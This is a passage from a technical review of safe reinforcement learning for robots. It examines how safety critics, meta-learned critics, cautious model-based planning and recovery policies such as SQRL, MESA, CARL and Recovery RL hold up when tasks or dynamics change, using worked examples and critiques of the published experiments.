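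The separate store limits the pessimism caused by data from unsafe early policies. Suppose a robot brakes when braking is safe, but half of the stored runs come from an early policy that then accelerated and hit the wall three steps later. At $\gamma = 0.7$, each of those runs contributes $0.7^3$, or 0.34, so the average over all runs is 0.17. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic would block braking because of what an abandoned policy did afterwards. Once the critic blocks those accelerations, the estimate for braking falls towards zero.

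Srinivasan and colleagues choose the threshold and the critic's discount factor during pre-training, because tuning them on the target task would cause real failures. They then reuse both settings with the critic on the target task.

### Learning the new task under the old critic

On the target task, the agent starts from its restrained pre-trained policy. At each step, it samples candidate actions, applies the critic's mask to them, and picks at random from those that pass, favouring the ones its policy makes more probable. If none pass, it takes the least risky candidate. SAC then updates the policy on the new reward, with the risk penalty described earlier.

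The fallback can only choose from the candidate actions sampled from the policy. If the policy samples hard braking 1 percent of the time, a set of fifty candidates will contain no hard braking in about 60 percent of cases, and the least risky candidate may still lead to the wall. SAC's reward for varied actions and the risk penalty both help.

### What the safety theorem requires

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi_i$ the agent uses on the target task satisfies

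$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{I}(s_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

This is a form of anytime safety, with the threshold $\epsilon$ as the limit. The proof rests on four premises, which they adopt for the analysis but not for their experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action in the agent's experience.
- An action either cannot lead directly to a given failure state, or does so with probability greater than $\epsilon$.
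- The pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets on the target task.
- In every state that is not a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that is not a failure.

The proof is by contradiction. If a restrained policy could fail, some action would lead directly to a failure state, and by the premise on minimum probabilities it would do so with probability greater than $\epsilon$. An exact critic would give that action a value above $\epsilon$, so the agent would have blocked it.

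This argument also explains how a critic could remain useful after the policy changes. A critic's estimate normally depends on what the agent does later, but an action that is likely to cause failure on the next step should get a high value whatever the agent does afterwards. If every dangerous action were like this, the agent could block them all under any policy and would never fail.

However, the premise on minimum probabilities has a small gap and is also very restrictive. The gap arises because the critic discounts a failure on the next step by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.7$, an action with a 12 percent chance of immediate failure has a value of 0.084, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the critic accepts the action even though the premise holds. Requiring a probability above $\epsilon/\gamma$, or about 14 percent, would fix this. The restrictiveness is a bigger problem, because the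 premise rules out small risks. The robot with the loose wheel violates it, with a 1 percent chance of failing on each step. The critic's estimate for that robot again depends on later behaviour, so the argument for reusing the critic with a new policy no longer works.

Exactness is a problem mainly because of where the critic learned. Srinivasan and colleagues define its value under the source dynamics, so a critic can be exact after pre-training and wrong on the target task. The size of the error depends on $\Delta_P$, the total variation between the two tasks' dynamics. For a fixed policy, comparing the two Bellman equations gives

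$$\big|Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{source}}(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\Delta_P}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.7$, a change of 0.04 can shift the estimate by up to 0.09, which is nearly the whole threshold. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is almost 4, which is too large to constrain a probability. The bound is also uninformative in a deterministic corridor, because slightly weaker brakes always put the robot in a different next state, which makes $\Delta_P$ equal to 1.

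Even on the source task, it is hard to learn an exact safety critic. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares SQRL's critic with the true safety values for a point whose acceleration the agent controls, which is essentially the robot in the corridor. The critic captured most of the safe states, but how well it classified them depended heavily on the threshold.

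Pre-training can also go badly. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes agents that reuse a pre-trained safety policy and its critic while they learn to reach goals. The agents made no mistakes over three training runs with one pre-trained safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst one. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the agent had recognised the danger but switched too late.

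The coverage premise conflicts with the purpose of transfer, since a robot that has to run faster than before will reach speeds it rarely or never reached in pre-training. The critic's network still gives a number for these states, and nothing in that number indicates whether any data support it. *SEVI* addresses this with a critic that has four outputs, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first gives the estimated risk and the other three give the uncertainty about it:

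$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $\nu$ measures how much evidence supports the estimate. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, reducing $\nu$ from 10 to 0.5 raises the uncertainty from 0.1 to 2 while the estimated risk stays the same. The robot switches to a recovery policy when either the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high. In tests on two simulated manipulation tasks and a real USB insertion task, this method reduced unsafe events by 13 to 57 percent compared with recovery-based safe reinforcement learning. But the uncertainty is also a learned output, so it too can be wrong far from the data.

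The last premise, that the agent always has an action that might avoid failure, is false whenever failure becomes unavoidable before it happens. A robot that is already too close to the wall to stop will soon reach a state in which every action ends in a collision. The premise is also too weak for the proof. An action with a 1 percent chance of avoiding failure satisfies it, but the critic would block that action and might leave the agent with none it is allowed to take. Srinivasan and colleagues state in their appendix that masking requires the policy to be able to propose at least one action with a value below the threshold.

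### The same critic with different brakes

Suppose the robot in the corridor learned its critic on a floor where it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second it needs $4^2/(2 \times 5) = 1.6$ metres to stop, so a good critic allows this speed 2 metres from the wall. On a different floor the robot can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 3.2 metres. The old critic still allows 4 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall. Even if the robot then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second.

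The critic's mistake covers a whole range of speeds, and its consequences depend on the direction of the change:

| Braking on the target floor | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Highest speed that can stop within 2 m | Effect of keeping the old critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 1.6 m | 4.5 m/s | None |
| 2.5 m/s² | 3.2 m | 3.2 m/s | Allows speeds from 3.2 to 4.5 m/s, which end in a collision |
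| 10 m/s² | 0.8 m | 6.3 m/s | Blocks speeds from 4.5 to 6.3 m/s, which are safe |

If only the goal changes, the physics stay the same. An engineer might move the mark where the robot should stop, or reward it for arriving sooner, but the robot would still need 1.6 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. A critic that assumes the robot will act as safely as possible from then on would therefore remain correct. A critic that assumes the robot will keep following the old policy might not, although retraining the policy under the critic's restrictions makes errors less likely. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the same property for safety filters that a robot learns from camera images, which can protect any task policy as long as the safety constraint is fixed.

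*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, makes a similar division. It suggests that general precautions, such as avoiding people and handling fragile objects carefully, may transfer more easily than physical constraints. Engineers have to work out spatial limits again for the new robot's geometry, sensors, payload and tools. In the corridor, hitting the wall is unsafe on every floor, but whether 4 metres per second is safe at 2 metres depends on the floor.

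### Falls, drops and lost performance

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. They compared it with plain SAC, which went through the same two phases without a safety critic, and with four earlier approaches to safe learning:

- Worst cases policy gradients learns a distribution over future rewards and optimises the predicted worst cases.
- Ensemble SAC trains ten reward critics and uses them for a cautious estimate.
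- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a safety constraint to each policy update.
- Risk-sensitive Q-learning counts estimated risk against reward. For this comparison, the agent started from SQRL's own pre-trained policy and used the safety critic's estimate as a penalty.

In the first environment, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal by either a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer route around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1 percent of the time. The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. In a version with more noise, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 went around the pits, and one with a threshold of 0.2 took the bridge.

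The second environment is a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. After pre-training at 0.3 metres per second, the robot had to learn to run at 0.4. With SQRL it fell about 5 percent of the time during learning, about a third as often as with plain SAC. The critic also made learning steadier, because without it the reward dropped sharply whenever SAC tried a policy that made the robot fall and ended the run early.

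A fall rate of 5 percent is a large improvement, but the theorem's premises would imply no falls. With SQRL's low discount factor, the threshold of 0.1 barely limits the risk over a whole episode, so it doesn't matter that 5 percent is below it. The comparison with SAC also combines two effects, because SQRL both starts the new task with a policy that learned alongside a critic and continues to block risky actions.

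One variant of the Minitaur task kept the speed the same but raised the friction under the feet by 25 percent. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL still worked, and that it also learned safely when they randomised the friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that a critic can still work after a change in dynamics. But the friction change was modest and in only one direction. For the robot in the corridor, 25 percent more braking force would shorten the stopping distance and make the old critic slightly too cautious. Extra grip isn't necessarily safer for a legged robot, which can trip as well as slip, but less friction would have been a harder test.

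In the third task, a simulated five-fingered hand that had learned to rotate a cube a quarter turn in four directions had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but plain SAC performed better despite more drops. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower performance to excessive caution. A critic that has learned that large movements tend to end in drops will discourage the movements that the harder task requires.

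Learning a hard task from scratch can also make an agent too cautious. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes agents that carry their parameters from easier levels to harder ones. In a reaching task, agents that trained directly on the hardest level became too cautious and left much of their permitted cost unused. Agents that trained on easier levels first made better use of it, and most of the algorithms performed better as a result.

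The trade-off was much smaller in a recent experiment on a real robot hand. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a hand in simulation to move a lightbulb, a knife, a wineglass and a rubber duck into requested positions. They then froze the policy and trained a filter that corrects its actions to prevent drops. On the real hand, with motion capture tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 over goals it had not encountered in training, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. When the hand relied on a wrist camera instead, drops fell from 88 to 46.

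Moving from simulation to a real hand changes the dynamics, and Chuang and colleagues tried to keep that change small. They measured the motors' response on a test bench, matched the delays in the hand's sensors and commands, and trained with varied friction and masses. They also used the filter with the same policy and objects it had trained on, so the new goals were a much weaker test than a completely new task would be.

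### Giving the policy safety information

A critic that vetoes actions can wrongly block safe ones. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the policy safety information as an extra input and letting the policy learn how to use it.

They train a "steps-to-cost" network to predict how soon the agent will reach an unsafe state. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the agent reached an unsafe state, or with the maximum horizon if it never did. For each state $s$, the network learns the probability $p_t(s)$ that this number is $t$. In the transfer experiments, the horizon was 80 steps, grouped into bins of four.

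This distribution contains more information than a critic's single number. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a 12 percent chance of failing on the next step and a certain failure 21 steps away both have a value of about 0.11. The agent should react to them differently, and the steps-to-cost distribution distinguishes them. When Mani and colleagues used a single failure estimate as the extra input, performance did not improve, because the algorithm they used already had a critic for costs.

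Unlike Srinivasan and colleagues, they trained the network on data from a range of recent policies so that it would cover more states. Pessimistic estimates are less harmful here because the policy can learn to give them less weight.

The extra input made learning safer even without any transfer. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, it reduced drops during training with CPO from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, the total collision cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997 and the success rate rose from 9 to 47 percent. These figures are averages over five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

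To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the network on PointButton1, where an agent has to press the right buttons while avoiding fixed hazards and moving objects. They then used it on PointGoal1, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The network needed the same inputs in both tasks, so the researchers merged the sensor readings into one set that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

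An agent that trained a new policy with the transferred network frozen learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than one using plain CPO. But its final performance was worse than that of an agent that trained its own steps-to-cost network on the target task. Mani and colleagues think this is because unsafe states are distributed differently in the two tasks. Updating the transferred network on the target task removed most of the disadvantage, and the agent still met its limit sooner than one that started from scratch. When the policy was transferred too, the frozen network again sped up learning, and updating the network improved both learning speed and safety.

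The frozen network also worked with cost limits it hadn't been trained under. That makes sense, because a limit on total cost doesn't change how far away the hazards are. But the network can't predict dangers beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start can no longer avoid that state, but the network would rate its current state as safe.

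### New robots, new rules and new goals

Replacing the robot is a harder test than changing the friction, because the same command can move two robots' arms differently. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one safety critic and one protective policy on four simulated two-armed robots, then used both on a fifth without further training. The critic receives the position and velocity of each part of the arm, and that part's distance and direction from nearby objects, so it can account for the new robot's shape. When the critic predicts a collision, the protective policy takes over.

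The researchers added an obstacle that the robots' motion planner did not know about. Without the filter, 64.1 percent of episodes included a collision. With it, the rate fell to 39.8 percent on robots from the training set and 49.8 percent on the unfamiliar robot, averaged over five versions of the experiment, each leaving out a different robot. Task success on the unfamiliar robot fell from 32.2 to 29.4 percent.

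The filter failed on one robot, Piper, which the average does not show. It reduced Piper's collision rate from 51.6 to 29.3 percent when Piper was in the training set, but increased it to 56.0 percent when Piper was not. So a transferred critic can make a new robot less safe than having no critic, and an engineer would not know this before testing it. Training on a variety of robots helped somewhat, as filters trained on only one left an average collision rate of 54.4 percent on the others. The results may also slightly overstate the filter's performance, since its pre-trained vision system may have already been trained on data from all five robots.

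Safety rules can also change, and a frozen critic will keep enforcing the old ones. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the same three researchers give the critic a written description of what the robot must avoid, so it can assign different values to the same scene under different rules without retraining. This reduced violations in picking, wiping and stacking tasks, but transferred only partially to rules absent from the training data.

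Recognising failure on an unfamiliar task is difficult even for systems that don't have to prevent it. *ReAP* (2026) describes a failure monitor for a robot that follows written instructions. Its developers trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others. They adjusted the alarm thresholds using data from the new tasks, which an engineer could not do safely if failures were harmful. Even with this adjustment, the monitor was only modestly better than the strongest alternatives, and they conclude that transfer between tasks remains difficult.

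Safe behaviour may transfer poorly for a more basic reason. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive a description of the task and must produce suitable behaviour. They prove that, in many simple linear systems, a slight change in the reward can change the best safe controller much more than the best ordinary controller. This makes it harder for a learner that has seen only some of the tasks to guess the right behaviour for the rest. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handles customer records, agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but generalised much less well to new tasks when the teacher was safe.

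In their linear systems, the dynamics stay the same and only the reward varies, which is the case where a safety critic should transfer best. Their proof doesn't apply directly to such a critic, because they define safety as keeping reward high under the worst disturbances, so what counts as safe depends on the reward. A critic with a fixed failure test only has to learn which actions lead to failure, and the agent can learn how to reach each new goal separately.

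## Adapting a safety critic when the dynamics change

Suppose a running robot loses power in one of its front joints. Hitting its head on the floor is still a failure, but a push from the back leg that used to carry the body forward may now tip it onto its head. In the critic's Bellman equation, the failure test $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same while the dynamics $P$ change. An old critic still correctly classifies a head on the floor as a failure, but it misjudges the risk of the steps that lead there, when the robot needs accurate estimates to avoid the fall.

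Luo and colleagues designed their method for changes like this, and give falling battery voltage and worn actuators as other examples. A robot's sensors often don't measure such a change directly, so it can be detected only from how the robot moves.

Storing the dynamics outside the critic doesn't remove the problem. Ju and colleagues compared a critic that scores actions directly with one that scores states and uses a fixed model to predict which state an action leads to. The state-scoring critic did clearly worse under disturbances and changed conditions because its model no longer matched the robot. So some part of the system has to learn the new dynamics, preferably from very little data.

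### Meta-learning the critic from accident logs

Luo and colleagues' method, MEta-learning for Safe Adaptation (MESA), trains a critic that a few updates can correct. It has three phases. The first uses logs from several environments that differ only in their dynamics. Let $\psi$ be the critic's parameters, $\mathcal{D}_i$ the log from environment $i$, and $L$ the usual critic loss. Applying MAML to the critic gives the objective

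$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

Each iteration uses five logs, with one trial step on each. Luo and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations, or 15,000 for the two legged robots.

In the second phase, the critic is trained for 500 ordinary gradient steps (100 in the navigation tasks) on a small log from the new environment. A recovery policy trains on the same log to choose actions with low estimated risk. In the third phase, the agent learns its task by trial and error, with the recovery policy ready to take over. Both the critic and the recovery policy keep learning during this phase.

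MAML does not evaluate the parameters before the gradient step, but this does no harm here because the critic takes its first gradient steps on recorded data, before it controls anything.

The obvious alternative is to train one critic on all the logs, then fine-tune it on the new log. The corridor example shows how the two approaches can differ. We can reduce the critic to one number $\theta$, its estimate of the distance the robot needs to stop from 2 metres per second. The correct value is 0.5 metres on the dry floor and 2 metres on the wet one. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)(\theta - 0.5)^2$ on the dry floor and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)(\theta - 2)^2$ on the wet floor, a gradient step of size 1 removes 90 percent of the error on the dry floor but only 20 percent on the wet floor.

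| | Starting estimate | After one step on the dry floor | After one step on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.77 m | 0.53 m | 1.02 m |
| Meta-learned | 1.90 m | 0.64 m | 1.92 m |

After one gradient step on the wet floor, the pooled estimate is about half the distance the robot needs. The meta-learned estimate starts close to the correct distance for the wet floor, where errors shrink slowly with more data, and the gradient step corrects it for the dry floor.

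### Starting out pessimistic

At first, the meta-learned critic reflects the logged behaviour, much of which was reckless, so it overestimates the risk for an agent that acts more carefully. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage. Safe experience can gradually lower an overestimate, but it may take an accident to correct an underestimate.

They attribute the pessimism to logs that consist largely of violations, but by their own counts, violations make up only 3.5 to 28 percent of the steps in the training logs. The pessimism probably comes more from what the recorded policies tended to do next. Their loss also has no term to enforce pessimism, unlike that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic. With the discount factor of 0.8 and risk threshold of 0.3 used for one of the legged robots, even an exact critic would allow an action that leads to certain failure six steps later.

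The published pseudocode contains a step that could undo the critic's pessimism too quickly. When the recovery policy intervenes, the pseudocode stores the rejected action with the outcome of the recovery action that replaced it. A critic trained on that record would learn that the rejected action was safe. This may be an error in the write-up that never affected the experiments.

### Logs and tasks

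Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated domains. In two navigation tasks, an agent must cross a plane without touching walls, and the coefficients that govern its motion vary. In the cartpole task, a cart must balance a pole that is 0.4 to 0.8 units long in training and 1 unit long in testing. The other two domains use HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that must keep its head off the floor, and Ant, a four-legged robot that must keep its torso off the floor. Each environment in these two domains disables a different joint.

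| Domain | Training logs | Steps per training log | Violations per training log | Steps in test log | Violations in test log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 680 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 1,200 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cartpole | 20 | about 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | about 400,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 3 | about 400,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

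These counts can include the same accident many times, because the recorded episodes continued after a violation and a robot lying on its head could add another violation at every step.

### When meta-learning beats pooled data

Luo and colleagues compared MESA with several alternatives, using five random seeds per method. One agent ignored safety. Another learned its critic from the test log alone, using 10,000 gradient steps in most domains instead of MESA's 500. A third used a pooled critic, fine-tuned for as many steps as MESA's. They also tested CARL, an earlier method that plans with a learned model of the dynamics, and a version of CARL restricted to logs.

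MESA cut violations during learning by up to half while keeping similar task performance. The largest gains were on the two robots with disabled joints. In navigation, it had only slightly fewer violations than the pooled critic. In cartpole, it performed the task about as well as the other methods.

Luo and colleagues suggest that in navigation, particularly in the second task, the safe behaviours hardly change with the dynamics, so a critic that fits the average environment also fits the new one. By contrast, disabling different joints produces robots that need different movements to stay upright, and a critic trained on all of them together may not fit any of them well.

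A result in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) supports this explanation. Suppose that in the same state, one action is better by $\delta$ in one environment and another action is better by $\delta$ in a second environment. A policy that can't tell the environments apart and picks the first action with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ in the first and $p\delta$ in the second. One of these is always at least $\delta/2$, however much data the policy has trained on. Han and Feng note that the same problem arises for safety when the safe actions differ between environments. A pooled critic can overcome this limit through fine-tuning, but that may take many steps. When Luo and colleagues moved the gaps in the walls of an example maze, the pooled critic adapted much more slowly than MESA's.

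MESA's advantage over the pooled critic may not come entirely from meta-learning. In the second and third phases, Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for MESA's critic and 0.0003 for the pooled one, so MESA's critic could change about three times as much in the same number of steps. Testing a pooled critic at the higher rate would show how much of the advantage comes from the meta-learned starting point.

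### Smaller logs and partial failures

On HalfCheetah, MESA did almost as well with a test log of 10,000 steps, or ten episodes, as with the full 40,000. It did worse with an eighth or a sixteenth of the full log, because the critic had too little data to learn which situations were dangerous.

In another test, the training logs came only from robots with joints that had lost all power, while the test robot's joints kept between 50 and 95 percent of theirs. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and earned more reward. This is encouraging because real joints often weaken before they fail. But a weakened joint is easier to handle than a dead one, and the critic still learned from a log from the new robot.

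More unusual faults could be harder to adapt to. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) argues that meta-learning relies on a task distribution, while real faults may be too varied and unpredictable to fit one. It instead studies continuing to train the healthy robot's policy on the broken robot. This requires no list of expected faults, but it may take more experience on the real machine, which would create more opportunities for accidents.

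### The accidents in the test log

The most serious objection to MESA is that its test log comes from the robot it is supposed to protect. To produce the HalfCheetah log, Luo and colleagues ran a random policy for the equivalent of forty full episodes and let it continue after each violation. They counted violations only from the third phase, after the log was complete. This favours MESA over the agent that ignored safety, which had no such log, but doesn't bias the comparison with the pooled critic, which used the same log.

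Ni and Kamgarpour set a stricter standard. They allow violations during training but none on the new task, because they assume the new task takes place in the real world. Collecting MESA's test log would violate this standard even before the agent starts learning.

In Luo and colleagues' setting, the algorithm receives a log that already exists, such as accident records from earlier deployments. If a company has operated a robot for years, the robot's accidents have already happened, and refusing to learn from them protects nobody. This is a good argument for using the log when the old records come from a robot with the same dynamics as the new one. It doesn't help a robot whose joint has just failed, because nobody has a log of that robot with that fault.

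A log that contains only safe behaviour is of limited help to a critic. If no recorded step is a failure, every training target is $\gamma$ times the critic's own estimate for the next step. The critic can then learn about danger only from estimates it already has, and the log won't correct them if they are too low. Safe data is more useful for learning a model of the dynamics. For example, a robot can measure how weak its brakes are by braking gently in the middle of the corridor, without going near the wall.

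### Planning with a cautious model

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method that carries over a model of the dynamics instead of a safety critic. CARL trains an ensemble of neural networks, usually five, in a range of source environments. Each network predicts the next state and the probability of a catastrophe, without an input that identifies the environment. The spread of their predictions therefore reflects how differently the environments can behave.

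On the target task, the agent simulates many possible action sequences and gives each sequence $A$ the score

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{n_i}{|E|}$$

Here $R(A)$ is the predicted reward, $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, $|E|$ is the number of networks, and $n_i$ is the number of networks that predict a probability of catastrophe above 0.5 at step $i$. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so each network that predicts a catastrophe at a step lowers the sequence's score by 10,000 points. In their driving task, the bonus for reaching the goal is only 100, so the penalty almost rules out a sequence whenever a safer one is available.

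In the corridor, some networks would at first predict strong brakes and others weak ones, so the robot would slow down early enough to stop even with weak brakes. As the networks trained on data from the new floor, their predictions would become more alike, and the robot could drive faster without needing a collision to learn the dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds. They allowed catastrophes in the source environments and counted them in the target environment. In the driving task, the agent trained with cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide and then had to turn a corner in a car 0.2 units wide. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL drove more slowly, took a wider turn and hit the edge much less often, and its collision rate fell as it adapted. In another task, a robot hand rotated two balls. It dropped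 them less often with CARL than with the same kind of model without a safety penalty, at all six ball sizes tested.

But CARL did not prevent failures when the dynamics changed too much. After training on poles between 0.4 and 0.8 units long, it failed in nearly every episode once the pole was 1.5 units or longer, as did almost all the other methods, though CARL kept the pole up for longer. More caution did not always help either. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the catastrophe cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, the car often did not turn at all, and sometimes hit another part of the road's edge instead.

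CARL doesn't need a log from the target, but it does need source environments to practise in, and it makes its first attempts at the target task in the real environment. It is unclear how CARL compares with MESA. Luo and colleagues report that CARL made little progress with the disabled HalfCheetah and Ant, and so had few violations. They suspect that its planning algorithm caused the lack of progress. But Zhang and colleagues, who designed the HalfCheetah task that Luo and colleagues adapted, found that CARL earned the most reward and had the fewest catastrophes of all the methods they tested on it. Such different results for the same method on similar tasks suggest that implementation details matter a great deal.

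### What later methods changed

Several later methods avoid the need for an accident log. In *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a dynamics model on a small amount of real data and use it in a control barrier function that corrects unsafe actions. A person can collect the data by driving the robot remotely, because the dynamics don't depend on who is driving. In tests on a real radio-controlled car, they report a 300 percent increase in the safety rate over the comparison methods under disturbances new to the car, such as dragging a box or chairs. Their safety guarantee requires a margin large enough to cover the model's prediction errors. Engineers can estimate that margin from the fine-tuning data, but data collected without a chair may be a poor guide to the errors when the car is dragging one.

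An agent can also adapt using safe demonstrations instead of an accident log. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) train policies for many trade-offs between reward and safety. On a new task, they estimate which trade-off best explains a few demonstrations, leaning towards safety. The agent doesn't need to know the safety limit or do any trial runs. But the method adapts to new limits and preferences, not to changes in dynamics such as a broken joint.

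Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation*, reverse MESA's assumption with COSTA, a method for tasks where the dynamics stay the same and the safety cost changes. An encoder, a network that summarises recent experience, must identify which safety rule applies. In the logs, safe robots under different rules go to different places, so the encoder may learn to recognise the places instead of the rules. COSTA therefore relabels the same recorded movements with the costs of another task, so that only the costs distinguish the two tasks.

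On a new task, COSTA tries behaviours suited to the training tasks and ends a trial early if its total cost exceeds a threshold. It then adapts using the highest-reward trial whose cost stayed within the safety limit plus a small tolerance. COSTA therefore needs no log from the new task, but the robot may still incur some cost during the trials.

Other researchers have replaced the gradient steps on a log with faster ways to adapt. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes an agent that builds a representation of the current dynamics as it acts and uses it in both its safety estimate and its shield. Li and colleagues similarly give their safety critic an estimate of which task the agent faces. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) also starts from a learned safety function, but refines it during operation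 with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical technique for finding the states from which a system can stay safe.

Han and Feng make the agent's initial caution adjustable. The agent trains entirely in simulation and learns the whole distribution of possible costs, so it can plan for bad outcomes as well as average ones. On the real system, it starts cautiously and accepts more risk as its estimate of the environment improves. In MESA, by contrast, the initial caution depends on how reckless the behaviour in the old logs was.

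## Carrying over a protective policy instead of a risk estimate

When a safety critic rejects an action, the agent needs another one. In SQRL, it takes the least risky of the actions its own policy proposes, though all of them may be unsafe. A protective policy is a separate policy that chooses actions to keep the agent safe or return it to safety. If the robot in the corridor is 0.52 metres from the wall, a critic might estimate the risk of coasting at 0.81, whereas a protective policy would brake. Engineers have to decide when the protective policy should take control and what the agent should learn from its interventions.

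### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the agent into two policies, an arrangement that Luo and colleagues later used in MESA. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

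The critic $Q$ estimates the risk of following this combined policy, so it takes later rescues into account.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a neural network that they train directly to lower the critic's risk estimate. The other plans ahead with a learned model of the dynamics to find the action sequence with the lowest total estimated risk. Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from a log of deliberately caused accidents, such as steering into the nearest obstacle. Both keep learning during the task.

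Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating towards the wall, and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the agent records only that it braked and stopped, the task policy learns nothing about accelerating and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train the task policy on the action it proposed, paired with what actually happened. It learns that when it accelerates there, the robot stops, so accelerating gains nothing. Without this relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the robot actually took, which avoids the problem in MESA's pseudocode.

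Relabelling also keeps the task policy from learning about the danger, so it could crash if an engineer later removed the recovery policy. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robots on real manipulation tasks, trains the task policy on the recovery action instead, so the task policy may learn the correction itself.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, with ten runs per method. Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Most of the other methods, including a version of SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so this is good evidence that a separate recovery policy makes better use of a critic than penalties or masking do. However, when the robot had to lift a block without toppling its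 neighbours, only the planning version of Recovery RL kept a clear lead. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning is less affected by the critic's errors.

The score can favor inactive robots, since one that never moves scores 1, while one with 100 successes and 150 violations scores only 0.67. But inactivity doesn't explain these results, because Recovery RL's success rate matched or beat the next best method's on all but one of the tasks.

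The Recovery RL paper also reports a test on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method, although each method was run only three times.

The remaining violations had different causes. In the block-lifting task, at least 95 percent happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the real robot, none did, so the critic had failed to detect the danger, and a better recovery policy would probably not have helped. The discount factor there was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05, so even an exact critic would have allowed an action that made a collision six steps later certain.

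These experiments don't test transfer to a new task, because the accident logs came from the same environments as the tests. Recovery RL's critic could also become wrong under a new reward, because the combined policy that it evaluates would change. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that lets the task policy act as long as a backup policy could still keep the agent safe with high enough probability. The safety proof holds for any task policy, including one trained on a new reward, so the shield is a better basis for reuse than the critic if the dynamics stay the same.

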